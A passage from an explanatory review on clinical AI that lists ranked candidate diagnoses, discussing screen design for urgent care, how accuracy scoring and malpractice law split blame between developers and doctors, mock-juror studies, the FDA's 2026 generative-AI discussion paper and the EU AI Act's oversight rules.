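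That prediction is untested because none of these experiments on reliance used a list. The advice in them was a single plan, percentage or medicine.

### Screens for urgent care

A screen for urgent care should give the doctor little to read or work out. Rahdari and colleagues showed five of their clinicians 14 ways of laying out an AI's reasoning about treatment options. The clinicians liked tables, cards and scores that kept everything in view, and disliked having to zoom or open layers. One said that the percentages did not "map to any decision I actually make". But the layout with numerical scores was the most popular, so the clinicians may have disliked only hedged numbers.

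These are the preferences of five people, and the researchers did not test whether any layout led to better decisions. Still, the dislike of opening layers counts against a screen that shows one diagnosis and hides the rest behind a button, because a doctor in a hurry may never press it. That design had looked promising in the film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues.

The tool could also give a short list ordered by danger instead of likelihood. For the man with chest pain, dissection would come first. A doctor who read only the first line would then see the diagnosis that is most dangerous to miss.

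The developer would have to decide when a dangerous but unlikely disease belongs at the top. Let *D* be the harm of giving a blood thinner to a man with a dissection, and *H* the harm of making a man with a heart attack wait for a scan. The software gives dissection a probability of 25% and heart attack 55%. Ignoring the other three diagnoses, scanning first is better if 25 × *D* is greater than 55 × *H*, so *D* must be more than 2.2 times *H*. If the probabilities were 2% and 90%, *D* would have to be more than 45 times *H*. A rule like this would keep dissection off the top line for most patients with chest pain, but it requires accurate probabilities and a number for each harm, which doctors may dispute.

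The order could also mislead. A doctor used to ranked lists might assume that dissection is the most likely diagnosis because it comes first, and withhold treatment from a man who is having a heart attack. A heading such as "Rule these out first" would reduce that risk if the doctor read it. And if dissection came first too often, doctors would learn to ignore it, as they do with other false alarms.

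A screen could instead name the two leading diagnoses and the one test that best separates them. For this patient it might read: "Heart attack or aortic dissection? Compare the blood pressure in both arms. If they differ, scan the aorta before giving a blood thinner." At 240 words a minute, a doctor could read that in about six seconds and know what to check without having to recall the diagnoses or the test.

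This design seems the most promising of these for urgent care, because it shortens the steps that a hurried doctor is most likely to skip. It would have lost nothing in the radiology trial, but 20 cases are too few to prove much, and the design would fail a patient whose disease was third on the list. The test can also mislead, because some people with a dissection have equal blood pressures in both arms, and a doctor who took a normal result to rule out dissection would miss them.

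Neither Harada and colleagues nor Rahdari and colleagues tested a list ordered by danger or a screen built around one test. Both designs are based on reasoning about what doctors skip, and a trial could show that doctors skip something else. The trial would need realistic time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists at work feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one, and the same is probably true of an emergency doctor with a full waiting room.

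Hospitals could also let doctors do some of the reading at a calmer time. The software could show its list when the nurse first records the man's symptoms, before the doctor has settled on a diagnosis, which is when a list helped general practitioners most. Staff could also rehearse with the tool. Boussemart and colleagues thought their participants would have coped better with the new orders if they had experienced such a change before.

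## Who is responsible for the choice

An emergency doctor may have only a minute to choose from a list, but if the patient dies, other people will have months to review her choice. Critics of candidate lists think this is unfair because the developer can point out that the list included the right diagnosis, while the doctor has to explain why she didn't choose it. Supporters reply that the doctor is responsible for the decision whatever the software shows her, so she should make it.

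### How accuracy scores divide the credit

Suppose the doctor chose heart attack, the first item on the list, but the man with chest pain turns out to have a pulmonary embolism, which was third.

| What the screen showed | Score for the software | Score for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| "Heart attack" only | Wrong | Wrong |
| Five diagnoses, using top-1 accuracy | Wrong | Wrong |
| Five diagnoses, using top-5 accuracy | Right | Wrong |

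The doctor accepted the software's leading answer in every row, but by top-5 accuracy the software was right and only she made a mistake. This inference is based on how researchers count accuracy and does not establish how courts or hospitals assign blame.

Such cases can be common. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, a doctor who took GPT-4's first answer would have been wrong in three of the 16 cases counted as successes under top-5 accuracy. A doctor who took the first answer from Google's AMIE would have been wrong in about half of the cases counted as successes under top-10 accuracy.

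Top-5 accuracy is poor evidence about who made a mistake, though reporting it isn't dishonest. A lawyer for the man's family could point out that the software put heart attack at 55% and pulmonary embolism at only 10%. Developers could make the comparison fairer by also reporting top-1 accuracy and how often doctors reach the right diagnosis when they use the list.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

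The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, except that this protects the technology at the operator's expense. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots made fatal mistakes. Elish argues that focusing on those mistakes can obscure how automation shaped the situation the pilots faced.

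A doctor with a list is in a partly similar position to Elish's operators. She makes the final decision, but she did not choose which diagnoses the software would list, how it would rank them or which patient details it would use. She has more control than the operators, though, because she can examine the patient, order a scan or ignore the software. The comparison fits best when her hospital requires her to use the tool or when she has no time to check it.

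In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton and colleagues worry that a clinician will do little more than check the AI's recommendation, without understanding or controlling how the software reached it, yet be legally liable if it causes harm. They also point to the distress clinicians can feel after harming a patient, and to the loss of time for discussing what the patient wants.

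Lawton and colleagues object to software that recommends a decision for the clinician to approve. Their argument applies only partly to a list, which gives the clinician more say in the decision. But a list doesn't help her understand why the software ranked, for example, heart attack first, so she could still be liable for an error that began in the software.

Patil and colleagues (2025) add in *Calibrating AI Reliance* that people unreasonably expect doctors to follow AI software whenever it is right and overrule it whenever it is wrong. Suppose the software is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor correctly decides whether to accept its answer 90% of the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong. She will reject 80 right answers and accept 20 wrong ones. Someone who knows the outcome can say she should have known better in each of those 100 cases.

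A list makes the clinician's job even harder, because after rejecting the first answer she still has to decide which of the others is right. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to share the burden, for example by giving doctors guidelines and training for working with AI. That seems fairer than leaving each doctor to discover the software's weaknesses while treating her own patients.

### When clinicians feel less responsible

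Decision support may also make clinicians feel less responsible than they are. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this a "moral buffer", because the computer lets people distance themselves from what they do. Most of the paper is about weapons, but it also discusses APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only, but Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to treat its advice as a rule and tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

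The same doctor can experience both this and a moral crumple zone, though the two may look like opposites. As she gives the blood thinner, she may feel that the software made the diagnosis, and then learn that her hospital, the family and the court all think she did. The danger is greatest when she feels much less responsible than other people will consider her to be.

A list might narrow that gap, because a doctor who picks one of five diagnoses can hardly think the computer chose for her. There is some evidence that this would help. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in a computerized flight simulation made fewer commission and omission errors, and performed better overall, than people who did not.

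But the experiment tested the effect of requiring people to explain themselves, and a doctor can pick the first item on a list without explaining anything. A hospital could ask for a one-line reason with either format. The reason would be most useful if the doctor gave it before acting, since she may write a later one only to defend what she has already done. Writing it would also take time she may not have.

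Cummings gives no experimental evidence that a particular screen creates a moral buffer, and does not compare lists with single recommendations. The paper's best evidence on how people see computers comes from interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Doctors who have spent years learning that they are responsible for their patients may feel differently.

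### Why a doctor might want the choice

In a malpractice case in the United States, the main question about a doctor's conduct is usually whether she acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same circumstances. The question is the same whether she used no software, accepted a single recommendation or chose from a list. Being wrong does not by itself make her liable. If the man with chest pain had a dissection, his family would have a strong case whichever format the doctor saw, because the difference between his blood pressures was on the chart.

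Supporters of lists can therefore argue that a list leaves the choice to the clinician, who is already responsible for it. A single recommendation might put her in a worse position if she disagrees with it. Suppose she scans the man for a dissection first and he turns out to have a heart attack, which destroys more heart muscle while he waits. If the screen showed only "heart attack", she has to explain why she delayed treating it. If dissection was second on a list, she can cite the list as a reason for the scan.

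The table shows how the screen would affect her defence after either mistake.

| What she did | What he had | Screen showed only "heart attack" | Screen listed dissection second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the blood thinner | Dissection | The software supported her decision | The software had named the diagnosis she missed |
| Scanned first | Heart attack | The software contradicted her decision | The software gave her a reason to scan |

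A list therefore makes it harder for doctors to defend following the first answer and easier to defend being cautious. Whether they benefit overall depends on which of these choices leads to more complaints. A doctor who knows the list will stay on record may also order tests for every item on it to protect herself, even when she thinks most of the tests are pointless.

### How mock jurors judged doctors who used AI

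Experiments where members of the public judge invented cases give some idea of how a jury might view the clinician's choice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had US adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

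When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Participants therefore seem to have weighed both the AI's advice and ordinary medical practice. This supports the concern that a doctor takes a legal risk by departing from a single recommendation, at least when it is for standard care.

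In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants about a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the problem than if the AI had also missed it or the radiologist had not used AI. They were not clearly more likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem than when no AI was used. They tended to be more lenient when told the AI's error rates.

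These results suggest that a list could increase a doctor's liability when it contains the diagnosis she missed, because jurors may think the AI found it. A doctor who copied the AI's single, wrong answer would be more like the radiologist whose AI had also missed the problem.

Jurors might not see a list this way. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the AI either found the abnormality or did not. An AI that gives dissection a probability of 25% falls between those two cases, and one that ranks it fifth, at 1%, has barely suggested it. Participants were more lenient when they learned the error rates, which suggests that showing a low probability beside an item might protect a doctor who passed over it. Without probabilities, jurors would have to guess how seriously she should have taken each item.

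Neither experiment compared a list with a single answer, and no published mock-juror study appears to have done so. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the same mistake to every participant and varying only what the tool displayed. Some participants would read that it showed only "heart attack", and others that it listed dissection second or fifth, with or without its probability.

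Even a good experiment of this kind would be an imperfect guide to real cases. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and when one does, the jurors hear medical experts and discuss the case with each other. A participant reading a short description online has only a few facts to consider, so the AI's advice may influence them more than it would influence a juror after a week of testimony.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

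In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on medical devices that use generative AI, software that writes text or creates images. Its discussion paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need, according to the FDA's web page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

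The FDA proposes to judge risk by how much the software does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of activity: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A list of five diagnoses would probably be non-directive, while "heart attack: give the blood thinner" would be action-directing. "Heart attack" alone is harder to place, because in an emergency it can amount to an order to treat.

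The FDA accepts that the line between non-directive and action-directing software may be blurred. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversation with software can also become more directive as it goes on. If a doctor receives five diagnoses and asks which one to treat, the software will reply with a single recommendation, so a developer who says the tool only lists options is describing just its first answer.

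The agency is also considering whether software carries different risks for generalists and specialists. This is a more realistic approach to human oversight than assuming any clinician can catch any error. A heart specialist might see at once why dissection should rank above heart attack for this patient, but a doctor who rarely sees chest pain might not.

The FDA envisions standard tests of the software, followed by what it calls clinical confirmation. Only some of the methods it suggests for this second stage would show how doctors use a list, which matters for the scoring problem.

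| Method | Would it show which diagnosis the doctor picks? |
|---|---|
| Running the software on past patients' data | No |
| Running it alongside real care without affecting that care | No |
| Having clinicians grade its output | No, only whether they think the list is good |
| Having it take part in staged consultations | Yes, if a doctor uses the list in them |
| Following its use with new patients | Yes, if doctors act on the list |

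A developer who used only the first three methods could report excellent top-5 accuracy without learning how often doctors choose the wrong item. The FDA says it might not require a study of new patients in every case. That is reasonable for low-risk software, but for a tool that lists several answers, it could leave the doctor's choice untested, even though the patient's treatment depends on it.

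The agency also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others should share the work of monitoring devices after they go on sale, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. If it did, doctors would use less thoroughly tested software and might also have to do some of the monitoring. Lenz doubts that the agency will go far with this, because it has been reluctant to make the same trade for other devices.

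According to Covington, the FDA's position is that a device's manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even though another company may have built the language model inside it. The agency asks how manufacturers should detect changes to the underlying model and respond to them. Such a change could reorder a tool's list of answers with nothing on the screen to warn the doctor.

### What doctors' groups and industry asked for

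The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

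The AMA adopted a policy in 2018, before this dispute, that commits it to explore the legal implications of health care AI, including liability. It has since reaffirmed that policy. In another policy, it argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the system's risks and prevent harm. That principle clearly serves doctors' interests, but it is also sensible, because a developer can test a tool on thousands of patients, while a doctor may see a few dissections in her career and never find out about the ones she missed.

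The principle works less well when a doctor chooses the wrong answer from a list. Suppose a company promises that its lists contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and they do. If a doctor passes over the right diagnosis in third place, the software has still performed as promised. Making the company responsible for performance would leave the doctor responsible for this mistake, unless performance includes how often doctors using the tool reach the right diagnosis. A group that wants developers to share responsibility for such mistakes would have to ask for that measure specifically.

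Industry's main concern was how the FDA would classify its products. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, supports judging risk by activity and consequences. But it wants objective criteria and worked examples, because the difference between non-directive and action-directing is "not self-evident". It also asks the FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output, how qualified that person is and how urgent the situation is.

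Counting the doctor's review as a safeguard makes sense, because a good doctor does catch errors. But a developer could then face lighter requirements because a doctor checks the software, and blame that doctor when an error gets through. The experiments on wrong advice and the work of Patil and colleagues both suggest that this check is weaker than it looks. The FDA would limit the problem if it gave little weight to the review when urgency leaves the doctor no time for it.

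The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would lead manufacturers to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. Critics made a similar complaint about the FDA's earlier preference for lists. If the agency regulated non-directive software much more lightly, developers would again have a reason to show five answers when one would serve the patient better.

The Chamber agrees with the FDA that a directive output is still directive when it adds "talk to your doctor." By the same reasoning, printing "the clinician must decide" under a ranked list would do little to reduce the first item's influence on the clinician, though it might help the developer defend itself in court.

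The dispute is mostly about future products, since MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA cannot settle who compensates a patient, because malpractice is mainly a matter of state law, but its decisions can affect the answer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review. If a diagnostic tool had that approval, an injured patient might be able to sue only the doctor and the hospital. Most AI devices reach the market by less demanding routes, which generally give their makers less protection. Software that avoids device regulation by offering a list would not have this defence.

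### Grading software by the authority it has

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes sorting clinical AI by how much authority a hospital delegates to it. The levels run from A0, where the software only informs, to A4, where it manages care and adapts as it goes. The table applies this scale and the FDA's to the man with chest pain. The placements are approximate because neither source discusses his case.

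| What the software does | FDA's level of activity | Liu and Liu's level |
|---|---|---|
| Displays his test results and a guideline | Non-directive | A0, informational support |
| Lists five diagnoses | Probably non-directive | A1, advisory support |
| Recommends a blood thinner | Action-directing | A1, advisory support |
| Prepares the drug order and waits for the doctor's approval | Action-taking with supervision | A2, human-confirmed execution |
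| Orders the drug within set limits, without asking | Fully autonomous | A3, bounded delegated action |
| Manages his treatment and changes its plan as he responds | Fully autonomous | A4, adaptive autonomous management |

A list and a single recommendation are both at level A1 because the level depends on who carries out the action and whether a person authorises it for that patient. A tool's description includes how strongly the software influences the decision, but this doesn't determine its level. On this view, changing from one answer to five does not give the doctor formal authority, because she already had it. The change may affect how much work she does and how other people judge her.

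The step from A1 to A2 could matter more. If approving "heart attack" also sends the drug order, the doctor settles the diagnosis and the treatment with one click and loses the pause in which she might have noticed the blood pressures. Liu and Liu require her authorisation at this level to be explicit, informed and specific to the patient. If she clicked after glancing at the first item for two seconds, her authorisation would be explicit and specific to the patient, but hardly informed.

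Above A2, the software can act without asking about each patient, so it is much harder to say that the doctor chose. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what the software may do and under what conditions, and link that permission to evidence from where they use it. This would at least show who decided to trust the software, which could be a hospital committee rather than the doctor on duty. The proposal is a viewpoint article, and they say researchers still need to test whether people classify the same tool the same way and whether the scheme improves care.

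### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely.

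The article does not favor lists over single answers. It mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give information or recommendations for a human decision, which covers both formats. A doctor may find it hard to interpret the ranking in a list of bare disease names, or to know when to override a single answer given without reasons. Developers could comply with either format if they explained the output well.

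Article 26 requires hospitals that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore places duties on both the developer and the hospital, and does not rely on the doctor alone. But a doctor who has been trained to recognise automation bias can still fail to resist it and choose the first item on the list, for example at the end of a night shift.

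These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not determine who compensates an injured patient. A separate EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a patient claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence, but the patient usually still has to show that the software was defective. That may be harder if the right diagnosis was third on the list.
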